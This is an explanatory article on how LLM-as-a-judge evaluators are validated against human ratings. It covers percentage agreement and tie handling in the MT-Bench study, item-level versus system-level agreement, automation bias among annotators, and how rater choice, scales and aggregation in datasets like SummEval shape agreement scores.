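# How AI Judges Are Validated Against Human Ratings and Crowd Preferences

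## What an AI judge is and what it means to validate one

An AI judge is a large language model (LLM) that evaluates the output of other language models. A developer writes a fixed prompt containing a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and the model returns a score or a choice, usually with a short explanation. Researchers also call this technique LLM-as-a-judge. It replaces human raters, who are slow and expensive. People usually defend it on the grounds that the judge's verdicts are close to those of human raters.

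AI judges became routine in about three years. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from four language-processing conferences. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of such papers used an AI judge. In 2025, 46% did, while 43% had people rate the output. Only 16% of that year's papers reported checking the judge against human ratings. The growth has continued into 2026. In medicine, the survey *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counted 7 studies from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

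### Why open-ended answers need a judge

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters, and an arithmetic problem by checking the final number. An essay or a piece of advice has no single right wording, so the computer has nothing to match it against.

Older automatic metrics were meant to avoid this problem. The best known, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer that a person wrote. If the reference is "The drug lowers blood pressure", the wrong answer "The drug raises blood pressure" shares four of its five words, while the right answer "Patients' hypertension eased after taking it" shares none. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which gave the technique its name, concluded that such metrics do not work for open-ended chat questions and that explicit marking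 rules for such questions are extremely hard to write.

### The forms a judge takes

In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it picks the better of two answers to the same question or declares a tie. To compare *n* models on *m* prompts, single-answer grading takes *mn* verdicts. Pairwise comparison takes *mn*(*n* − 1) if every model meets every other and the judge sees each pair in both orders, a precaution against favouring whichever answer comes first. For ten models and 500 prompts, that is 5,000 verdicts against 45,000. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with one fixed opponent. Zheng and colleagues warned that single scores may miss small differences between two answers and may shift when the judge model changes.

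Reference-guided grading adds a reference solution to the judge's prompt. It helps most where the judge might otherwise accept a plausible mistake. One test used ten mathematics questions and showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, making 20 cases. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of them without a reference solution and in 3 with one.

With a checklist, the judge assesses a response against yes/no criteria ("Does it name the side effects?", "Does it advise seeing a doctor?"), and the score is the number or share of criteria that the response meets.

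An example from Zheng and colleagues shows how a pairwise judge works. A user asks what happens to the money supply if the Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asks for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A, an early model without chat training, gives three variations on "increasing the money supply". Assistant B gives a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, is given both conversations in full. It writes that A is repetitive and lacks clear examples, while B is relevant, accurate and more helpful. In the stricter version, the judge is then given the same pair with the positions swapped. B wins only if the judge prefers it again, and otherwise the pair counts as a tie.

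B's answer contains a mistake, though. In its first example, mortgage and credit-card rates rise when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, but these purchases raise bond prices and push interest rates down. GPT-4 nevertheless called the answer accurate. Choosing B was still reasonable because A hardly answered the question.

### Construct, validity and reliability

Whether GPT-4 judged that item well depends on what the verdict was meant to measure. Measurement theory, which developed around psychological and educational tests, uses the term "construct" for the quality that a score should capture. The verdict looks right if the construct is helpfulness, but if it is factual correctness, GPT-4 missed an error.

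Validity is the degree to which the evidence supports an interpretation of a measurement's scores. Reliability is the degree to which the measurement gives the same result when repeated. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) explains that random error makes a measurement unreliable, while systematic error, which skews results in the same direction every time, makes it invalid.

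A judge can be perfectly repeatable and still useless. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) describe a judge that always picks the answer in the first position. Its verdicts never change between runs, but they carry no information about the answers. Two real models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed a milder form of this problem. Both scored above 0.95 for agreement with themselves across runs, where 1 is perfect. The test showed them every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have picked the first position 50% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate differed from 50% by 12.5 percentage points, and Qwen 3 8B's by 19 points.

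Repeating a judgment and taking the majority verdict reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too harsh. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had judges repeat each verdict many times and found that a majority vote of 11 runs was enough, on average, to recover the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation between runs came from temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. Setting it to zero made the judges more consistent but barely changed their severity. The average score of each of the 11 judges moved by no more than 9 points in 1,000.

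Reliability figures need careful reading because they can reflect the answers being judged rather than the judge. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows this with KR-20, a standard measure of how consistent the yes/no items of a checklist are with one another. KR-20 was 0.5231 on verdicts with no scoring errors and 0.5223 on those of Claude Haiku 4.5, so the low value was not evidence of a mediocre judge.

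Chehbouni and colleagues found that early studies of AI judges relied mainly on convergent validity, which is support from correlation with another measure of the same construct. That other measure is nearly always human ratings. This is a sensible place to start, but the evidence is only as good as the ratings, which critics argue are often weak. Other AI judges cannot serve as the second measure either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases, three AI judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did, yet they did not track the humans' average score.

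### Valid for what?

Validity belongs to a particular interpretation of a judge's scores for a particular purpose, not to the model itself. A company choosing between two general chatbots might reasonably use the GPT-4 judge from the bond example to identify the one whose answers people will find more helpful. If a bank used the same model, prompt and scores to stop false financial statements from reaching its customers, the evidence supporting the first use would be of very little help in validating the second.

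*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) tested 11 language models on 20 datasets with human annotations. How well the models reproduced those annotations depended on the property they were judging, how expert the human raters were, and whether a person or a machine had written the text. A claim that an AI judge is valid therefore needs to specify the task, the items, the raters and the use. For example, the claim might be that a particular model, with a particular prompt, ranks English customer-service replies by politeness much as experienced agents do, well enough to choose between two versions of a chatbot.

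### Single verdicts and whole models

How a judge will be used also determines which level of evidence matters. Item-level evidence measures how often the judge agrees with people on individual answers or pairs of answers. Anyone who uses a judge to grade individual students or filter out individual bad responses needs this kind. A developer choosing between models needs system-level evidence. To get it, a researcher combines many verdicts into a score for each model, such as its share of wins, and checks whether the scores rank the models in the same order as human ratings do.

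A judge can agree with people on most individual comparisons and still rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 60 of 100 prompts. One judge is right on 70% of the pairs and errs at the same rate whichever model people preferred. It gives X 42 of the 60 wins that people gave it, plus 12 that people gave Y, so X still wins with 54. A second judge is right on 88% of the pairs, but all 12 of its mistakes favour Y, so X loses with 48. Averaging over many prompts keeps evenly spread errors from changing which model wins, but it does not correct errors that consistently favour one model.

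An ordinary item-level test cannot detect the lopsidedness because it does not account for which model wrote which answer. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) set out to fix this in *JuStRank*. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, also found that the judges most accurate on single items do not always produce the best rankings. This gap predates AI judges, and *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) traces it to work from 2017 in which word-overlap metrics did better on whole systems than on single sentences.

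In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) measured agreement at both levels on the same 4,000 comparisons between nine models. The comparisons came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous responses. They used Cohen's kappa for item-level agreement, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. They used Kendall's tau for system-level agreement, which runs from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

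| Judge | Item level (kappa) | System level (tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Nine models make 36 pairs. A tau of 0.89 means that the judge ordered only two of those pairs differently from the voters, while a tau of 0.17 means that it ordered 15 differently. The top two judges therefore ranked the models almost as the voters did, although they agreed with the voters only weakly on single items. Part of the reason for the weak agreement is that each comparison had only one user's vote, and another user might have voted differently. But a judge with low item-level agreement can also rank the models poorly, as the bottom row shows.

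### The chain of validation

A typical validation study collects human ratings for some items, compares the judge's ratings with them and then uses the judge. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) point out that this comparison, usually a correlation with a reference measure, covers only one aspect of validity. It also comes after a series of other steps, any of which can fail. *SciIntBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models follow research integrity norms when a prompt pushes them not to, documents these steps better than most studies do.

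1. Sample the items. The benchmark produced 21,600 responses, and its makers drew 1,000 of them for checking, 200 from each of five ways of framing the prompt. Agreement was lowest on the covert framing. A sample that left those prompts out would have flattered the judges.

2. Collect human ratings. Three annotators labelled each response independently, using the same rubric as the judges. Many studies leave readers guessing at this point: Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, found that only around half of the papers they examined included the guidelines for their human raters.

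3. Combine the ratings into one reference label for each item. SciIntBench took the majority. A response that split the annotators two to one then counts the same as one on which all three agreed.

4. Run the judge. GPT-5.5 returned a usable verdict on 997 of the 1,000 responses and Claude Opus 4.7 on 973. The others drop out of the comparison, which makes a judge look better than it is if it tends to fail on the hard ones. The judge should also face the same task as the raters did, and often it does not. The human raters behind SummEval, a much-used collection of news summaries, saw five summaries side by side and scored them from 1 to 5. In their 2025 paper Chehbouni and colleagues list later studies in which AI judges scored summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

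5. Compute a statistic. GPT-5.5 matched the majority label on 90.8% of its cases and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91.5%. High percentages come cheaply when most items deserve the same label, so the study also reports kappa, which corrects for chance: 0.857 and 0.868.

6. Compare the statistic with a yardstick, since no number is good or bad on its own. The common choice is how well human raters agree with each other. In the essay-scoring audit the yardstick was the typical gap between two trained raters, and the best judge beat it on only one of four sets of essays. Where raters hardly agree among themselves, the bar is much lower.

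7. Apply the judge elsewhere. For SciIntBench this was a short step, because the judges' remaining verdicts concerned responses from the same benchmark. Other researchers pick a judge because it did well against the human labels of a well-known benchmark, then use it on different prompts, newer models or another quality altogether. The agreement figure still describes the old items, and for the new ones there may be no human ratings at all.

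## Percentage agreement and the 2023 study that made it the usual evidence

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. If an AI judge and a person compare the same 50 pairs of answers and agree on 40, their agreement is 80%. In June 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Researchers still cite that result when they introduce their own judges, as in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach. The figure is accurate, but it depends heavily on which votes the researchers counted and which models they compared.

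### How the study worked

The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with ten in each of eight categories, such as writing, mathematics, coding and the humanities. Every question has a follow-up. For example, a model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered all the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1, and the smaller Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B.

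The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. A rater saw a question with answers from two unnamed models, picked the better answer or declared a tie, and then did the same for the follow-up question. The instructions were close to GPT-4's prompt, with an added request to use ties sparingly. Raters could skip up to five questions if they did not feel confident, which probably kept some of the hardest items out of the data. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

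A second, larger test used 3,000 votes drawn at random from the 30,000 that Chatbot Arena had collected by then. Arena users asked their own questions and were unpaid. The study measured agreement between people only on MT-Bench, so the claim that GPT-4 agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is based on the students' votes.

Zheng and colleagues defined agreement between two types of judge as the probability that a randomly chosen judge of each type would give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. For agreement among humans, the two judges must be different people.

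Under this definition, a judge that sides with the majority has an advantage over a typical person. Suppose three raters vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of raters agrees, so human–human agreement on that question is one third. If GPT-4 votes A, it agrees with two of the three raters and scores two thirds. The researchers pointed this out. A judge can therefore score higher than the human–human figure by being less erratic than one person.

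### What happens to the ties

The study measured agreement in two ways. The first included every vote, whether for A, B or a tie, so random guessing would agree 33% of the time. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with 66% of human votes, and humans agreed with each other 63% of the time. On the follow-ups, the figures were 66% and 67%, respectively.

The second count includes only cases where both sides named a winner, so random guessing would produce 50% agreement. On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with 85% of human votes, and humans agreed with each other 81% of the time. The widely cited "over 80%" figure comes from this count.

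No verdict changed between the two. The published percentages and totals make it possible to work out roughly how the 1,343 first-turn comparisons between GPT-4 and a human vote turned out:

| Outcome | Votes (approximate) |
|---|---|
| Both chose the same winner | 730 |
| They chose opposite winners | 129 |
| Both declared a tie | 156 |
| One declared a tie, the other chose a winner | 328 |

The first count is (730 + 156) / 1,343, or 66%. The second is 730 / (730 + 129), or 85%. It leaves out 484 votes (36% of the total), including nearly three quarters of the disagreements. Part of the rise also comes from a higher rate of chance agreement, which is 50% in the second count and 33% in the first. The first figure is 33 percentage points above chance and the second is 35. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance more carefully.

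Leaving out ties also helps judges that often fail to reach a stable verdict. The Arena votes show how much:

| Judge on Arena votes | All votes | Non-tied votes only | Share of votes dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, comparing pairs | 64% | 87% | 37% |
| GPT-4, scoring answers singly | 60% | 85% | 41% |
| GPT-3.5, comparing pairs | 54% | 83% | 49% |
| Claude v1, comparing pairs | 53% | 84% | 52% |

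GPT-4 leads Claude by 11 points on the first count but by only 3 on the second, where Claude's 84% covers fewer than half of the votes. The second count excludes flipped verdicts along with the other ties, so it doesn't penalize a judge for inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues noted that the other judges also performed well when they gave a definite verdict, but that GPT-4 gave one far more often.

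Votes are more likely to be dropped when the two models are closely matched or the question is open-ended. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 98.8% of comparisons between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B, a very uneven match, but on only 67.5% of those between GPT-3.5 and Claude v1. In a test with two similar answers to each question, GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of mathematics and coding items, 42% of writing items and 36% of humanities items. The second count is therefore likely to lose more of the open-ended writing that people most need an AI judge for.

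Researchers in machine translation had the same problem with older automatic metrics. In *Ties Matter*, Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) rounded a metric's precise translation scores into a few broad bands, so translations of similar quality received identical scores. For some source sentences, all the translations tied, so the correlation with human scores was undefined and the usual procedure dropped those sentences from the average. The metric's measured correlation rose by a large margin, even though rounding only removes information.

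Their remedy is to keep all pairs and give credit for a correctly predicted tie:

accuracy = (pairs ranked correctly + pairs correctly called ties) / all pairs

This is the same calculation as the 66% count. A metric that almost never produces a tie will miss nearly every tie in the human scores, so Deutsch and colleagues convert small score differences into ties before they compute the accuracy.

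The cutoff for a tie can change the result a good deal. *SeaExam and SeaBench* (2025), which tests models in Southeast Asian languages, used GPT-4o to score answers and treated two scores as tied if they differed by 1 or less. GPT-4o matched the human raters on 64.9% of votes when ties were included and 91.3% when they were excluded. The researchers compared these figures with about 65% and 81.5% for the human raters of MT-Bench, so GPT-4o was almost ten points higher without ties but about equal with them.

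The comparison is also weak because the human figures from 2023 describe students judging six particular models in English. *MindTailor* (2026), a study of personalised emotional support, also uses 63% and 81% as its reference point. Agreement among graduate students about a travel blog is poor evidence of how often trained evaluators would agree about a reply to someone in distress.

### Easy pairs and hard pairs

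Agreement also depends on how different the two answers are. Zheng and colleagues grouped the non-tied votes by pair of models and compared agreement with the gap between the models' win rates. GPT-4 agreed with humans about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when they were very unequal.

The mix of pairs in a test can therefore set the headline number. Imagine a judge that agrees with people on 70% of close pairs and 98% of unequal pairs, and give it three different tests of 100 pairs:

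| Close pairs | Unequal pairs | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 75.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 84.0% |
| 20 | 80 | 92.4% |

The judge is equally good in all three rows. A researcher could move it from the first row to the last by adding a few weak models to the set being compared.

MT-Bench included models of very unequal quality. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, was in 5 of the 15 possible pairings, and its win rate was between 2% and 15% in every category. Agreement on pairs like these is weak evidence that a judge can assess an answer. If people prefer GPT-4's answer to LLaMA-13B's on 95 out of 100 questions, always picking GPT-4 will match their preferences 95% of the time, whatever the answers contain.

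However, low agreement on close pairs is partly due to disagreement among people. If 55 of 100 people prefer answer A and 45 prefer B, the best any judge can do is choose A and agree with 55% of them. Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that mistakes on close pairs often do little harm. They simulated judges that all picked the human's winner exactly 60% of the time but made their mistakes on different kinds of pairs. The judges whose errors fell on the most unequal pairs recovered the human ranking much less well than the others.

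That argument is persuasive when the aim is to sort a wide field of models. It is weaker when a developer wants to know which of two strong models is better, because that task consists entirely of close pairs. Brocai and Becker accept that such pairs will matter more as judges improve. They recommend reporting agreement separately for easy and hard pairs, which suits both uses because readers can look at the figure for the kind of comparison they plan to make.

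### When raters saw GPT-4's reasons

When GPT-4 and a rater disagree, the rater might be wrong. To explore this, Zheng and colleagues showed the rater GPT-4's explanation whenever the two votes differed, and introduced it as a judgment that disagreed with the rater's choice. The rater could call the explanation wrong, call it reasonable but keep the original vote, or call it reasonable and change the vote. Raters found the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

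The researchers took this as a sign that GPT-4's judgments may help people make better ones, which could well be true in some cases. In one example, the user wanted headlines about bio-energy that also dealt with the ethical dilemmas, and GPT-4 pointed out that one assistant's headlines left the ethics out. A rater may have missed this omission but can check for it in the text.

But people also tend to accept what a computer suggests, a tendency known as automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect in a preregistered experiment with 410 annotators. In the main part, people labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations about health and vaccines. Some worked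 unaided, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

The researchers combined five people's labels for each excerpt by majority vote, then graded GPT-4's labels against the result using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both wrong and missed labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked unaided and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions as text. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, so the people's labels had moved towards the model's. *The LLM Effect* (2024) found a similar effect among expert annotators, whose overlap with a model's labels was 43.9% when they worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

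Annotators in these experiments saw the suggestions before deciding, whereas the MT-Bench raters in the 2023 study had already voted, and people who have committed to an answer may be harder to persuade. Even so, the 34% is not a valid estimate of how often the humans were wrong. Raters saw an argument only when GPT-4 disagreed with them, so any change of mind had to favour GPT-4. The study had no comparison group that read an equally fluent argument for the other answer.

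GPT-4 could also defend a mistake convincingly. It approved two wrong answers to a simple logic puzzle about fruit prices and argued that they were right, although it solved the puzzle correctly when asked directly.

The 75% is even weaker evidence. In about 41% of cases (75% minus 34%), raters found GPT-4's judgment reasonable but kept their own. In many of these cases, they probably thought either choice was defensible.

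### The same votes three years later

In July 2023 LMSYS (2023), the group behind Chatbot Arena, released about 3,300 of the MT-Bench votes, which let developers test any new judge on the same data. Scores soon stopped rising. The judge in *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), trained on synthetic examples without human preference labels, agreed with 79.5% of the non-tied votes, about the same as GPT-4.

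By 2026 the judges were far stronger, but they agreed with humans about as often as before. The 21 models that Norman and colleagues tested each agreed with between 79% and 85% of the human votes that named a winner. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 83.2%, and GPT-5.4, from 2026, scored 83.6%. This measure is slightly stricter than the one behind GPT-4's original 85%, because it counts a judge's ties as disagreements instead of excluding them.

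Disagreement among the human raters leaves little room for a judge's score to improve. According to *Rating Roulette* (2025), 761 of the MT-Bench examples have more than one human vote, and 599 of those have exactly two. When two raters choose opposite winners, a judge can agree with only one of them. If raters agree on 81% of items and split on the other 19%, even a perfect judge scores 81% plus half of the remaining 19%, or about 90%. Zheng and colleagues reported the same ceiling for first-turn answers. A judge that already scores 85% can gain at most about five points, and it loses credit whenever it catches an error that the students overlooked.

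## How the human ratings are collected and turned into a reference label

How much raters disagree depends partly on the items and partly on how researchers collect the ratings. Before measuring how well a judge agrees with humans, researchers have to choose the raters, write their instructions, pick a scale and merge several opinions into one reference label. These choices can change the judge's score substantially even if the judge stays the same.

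SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries, is a useful example because its makers described their procedure in detail and later researchers tested many judges on it. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) explain in *SummEval* that they took 100 news articles at random and collected summaries of them from 16 models. Eight people scored each summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- Coherence: the sentences form an organised whole.
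- Consistency: the article supports every statement in the summary.
- Fluency: the individual sentences are well written and grammatical.
- Relevance: the summary contains only the important content.

### Who rates

Five of the eight raters were crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate to take part. The other three were experts who had written about automatic summarisation. Both groups followed the same instructions, but the correlation between their averaged scores was close to zero.

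A judge therefore can't correlate highly with both groups' scores, because the squares of its correlations with two uncorrelated sets of scores can't add up to more than 1. For example, a judge whose correlation with the experts is 0.9 can have a correlation of at most 0.44 with the crowd workers.

Three summaries of a story about a guard who slipped outside Buckingham Palace show where the groups parted. The figures are average scores:

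| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well written and accurate | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Unclear pronouns and factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Accurate, but repeats words | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The experts lowered the score for the criterion that the summary failed. The crowd workers' scores hardly changed, and Fabbri and colleagues suspect that a general impression of each summary influenced all four scores. An AI judge that detected the factual errors would agree with the experts but score worse when validated against the crowd's ratings.

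High agreement among raters does not show that they are good at the task. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among any number of raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It was higher for the crowd workers (0.49) than for the experts in their first round (0.41).

The choice of raters depends on what the ratings are meant to measure. Experts can better judge whether a summary is accurate, while ordinary users, such as the voters on Chatbot Arena, are the best source for which answers users like.

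### What raters are told

Instructions determine what raters think a criterion means. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation that found researchers often defined their criteria vaguely or not at all. When that happens, each rater uses their own definition, and the judge is measured against ratings that mix those definitions.

New instructions also take a few rounds to settle, according to *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a checklist for designing human evaluations. It recommends tracking agreement between raters throughout, since a sudden change may mean that the guidelines or the raters have changed. For factual qualities such as truthfulness, it recommends having raters extract the facts from the text and verify each one instead of giving a rating, which leaves less room for general impressions.

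Some researchers add test questions to find raters who have misunderstood the task. In their experiment on AI-suggested labels, Schroeder and colleagues gave each annotator two test questions, chosen from items on which nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed. Annotators failed 11.6% of these questions. Dropping people who fail raises agreement. This is fair if they weren't paying attention, but if the test questions are debatable, it removes people with a minority view.

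With SummEval, the judges' instructions often differed from the raters'. Chehbouni and colleagues compared the original instructions for fluency with those in three papers that tested judges on the dataset:

| | Definition of fluency | Scale | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original raters | Sentences are well written and grammatically correct | 1–5 | Five summaries side by side |
| Judge paper A | Grammar, spelling, punctuation, word choice and sentence structure | 1–3 | One summary at a time |
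| Judge paper B | The original one, but with one star labelled "disfluency" | 1–5 and 1–100 | One summary at a time |
| Judge paper C | None | A choice between two summaries, or 1–10 | Pairs, or one at a time |

"Disfluency" is an odd label for a badly written sentence, because the word normally refers to interruptions in speech. The rating format probably matters more than the label. Every group of five summaries included the reference summary from the original news dataset, which gave the raters a common point of comparison that a judge scoring one summary at a time doesn't have.

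If one of these judges disagrees with the SummEval labels, it may be bad at assessing fluency, or it may be assessing something different from what the human raters assessed. Readers also can't use the published scores to tell which judge is best, because the judges did different tasks.

### Whether raters work blind

Raters who know which model wrote an answer may score the model's reputation rather than the answer, so most careful studies hide the models' names. They should also hide the AI judge's verdict, because annotators who saw GPT-4's labels in an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shifted their own labels towards GPT-4's.

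Telling annotators that the suggestions came from an AI did not prevent this. The researchers tried unattributed suggestions, suggestions marked as coming from AI, and labels already highlighted on the screen, none of which saved time. In each case, a majority of annotators chose 81% to 87% of GPT-4's labels, compared with 40% when people worked unaided. One label, for people who based their vaccine decisions on data, was used 19 times when annotators saw unattributed suggestions, up from 4.

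Agreement among the annotators also rose. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five independently chose was 8% when they worked unaided and 38% when the labels were already highlighted. A researcher who looked only at agreement among annotators would think the ratings had improved.

### The scale

People and models can use the same scale differently. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared how often each score appeared in SummEval. Human raters gave fluency a 5 in 88% of their ratings, while GPT-4o did so in only 3% and mostly gave a 3 or 4.

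That alone keeps exact agreement low. The model and the human ratings can match on each score from 1 to 5 only as often as whichever uses that score less. Adding up these smaller shares gives GPT-4o a maximum of 15%, even if it ranks the summaries sensibly. Gemini-Pro's maximum is 12%, but it rose to 72% when the prompt included four examples and the model gave many more 5s. Much of the apparent disagreement in such a test comes from different standards for giving a 5.

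In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared rating scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, once on each scale. Raters could give fractional scores, so they could make fine distinctions even on the 0–5 scale.

The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which compares disagreement between raters with the differences between items. For *n* items and *k* raters, the version they used is:

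ICC = (MS_items − MS_error) / (MS_items + (*k* − 1) × MS_error + (*k*/*n*) × (MS_raters − MS_error))

MS stands for mean square, a measure of variation. MS_items measures differences between the items' averages, MS_raters measures differences between the raters' averages, and MS_error measures the remaining variation. Suppose people score three answers 2, 3 and 4, and a judge scores them 3, 4 and 5. The ordinary correlation is 1 because the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. The mean squares are 2, 1.5 and 0, so the ICC is 2 / (2 + ⅔ × 1.5), or 0.67. The ICC is lower than the correlation because the judge scores every answer one point higher than people do.

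Li and colleagues compared the average score of the twelve people with that of the six models:

| Benchmark | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of sentences) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
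| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
| All 150 items together | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall and on four of the six benchmarks. It also had the smallest average gap between human and model ratings, at 11.1% of the scale's range, compared with 12.2% on 0–10 and 11.5% on 0–100. These differences are small for 150 items, and 25 items per benchmark are too few to show which scale is best for each one. The results are a modest reason to avoid 0–10 and very little reason to prefer 0–5 to 0–100.

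The choice of benchmark made a much larger difference. The overall ICC of 0.853 is also higher than the six benchmarks' average of 0.72 on the same scale, because mixing very different tasks makes the items vary more, which raises the ICC. MT-Bench had a far lower ICC than ToxiGen, even though its average gap on the 0–5 scale was smaller (8.5% of the range, compared with 13%). The MT-Bench scores were bunched together, so even small disagreements were large relative to the spread of scores.

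Scores from different scales are not interchangeable. When Li and colleagues compared each model with itself across the three scales, the average ICC was 0.96 on MoralChoice but only 0.74 on MT-Bench. The difference between rater groups also depended on the scale. On the 0–10 scale, the models agreed more with the six women (0.805) than with the six men (0.751), while on the 0–5 scale the figures were almost equal. With so few people in each group, a couple of unusual raters could produce that gap.

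### Which items, and how many ratings for each

A researcher can use a random sample to estimate how a judge will do on typical items, but the sample may contain very few poor outputs. The models in SummEval, for example, date from 2017 to 2019, and most of them averaged above 4.7 out of 5 for fluency. A program that gave every summary a 5 would match 88% of the human fluency ratings. To test whether a judge can recognise clumsy prose, the researcher needs to add more examples of it, and should report the results for those examples separately because the sample no longer reflects how often such prose occurs once they are added.

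The fewer raters an item has, the more its label depends on chance. Suppose 60% of all possible raters would call a reply safe and 40% would call it unsafe. If three randomly chosen raters vote, the majority will say "unsafe" 35% of the time. With five raters this happens 32% of the time, and with 25 it happens 15% of the time. A judge that always agreed with the majority of all possible raters would therefore often disagree with the reference label, because of which raters happened to be chosen.

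Items that divide raters almost evenly are common in some fields. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), a study of chatbot safety, found that a large pool of raters split almost evenly on about a quarter of the conversations. Three raters drawn from an evenly split population will all agree one time in four, so a small panel can make a disputed item look settled.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more raters or more items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) simulated comparisons of two models against human ratings. With 1,000 items and mean absolute error as the measure, establishing that one model was closer to the human ratings took at least 25 raters per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion for rankings of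 whole systems, finding that rating every document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

These results are compatible because the goals differ. In a ranking, errors on individual items partly cancel out, so covering more items helps. They cancel much less when the measure is a judge's distance from the human score on each item, because a noisy score adds to the distance in either direction. In the 2024 simulation, the better choice also depended on the measure. When the measure was the number of items each model won, adding items helped more than adding raters.

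Even 25 raters may be too few if people have habits that carry over from one item to the next, such as a tendency to rate harshly. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) included those habits in its calculations for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

### Combining the ratings

Different ways of combining the same ratings can produce different labels. If five people rate an answer 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, the majority label is 1 and the mean is 2.6. A judge that gives the answer a 1 matches the majority label but is 1.6 points below the mean, while a judge that gives it a 3 is close to the mean. The mean suits scales on which the gaps between scores are meaningful, but here it suggests a middling answer even though no rater gave it a middling score.

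Another method is adjudication, in which raters or a senior colleague review disagreements. SummEval's experts did this in a second round. If one expert's score was more than 2 points from another's and the other two experts' scores were close together, the first expert had to recheck theirs. In less clear-cut cases, all three rechecked their scores and could see each other's. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71.

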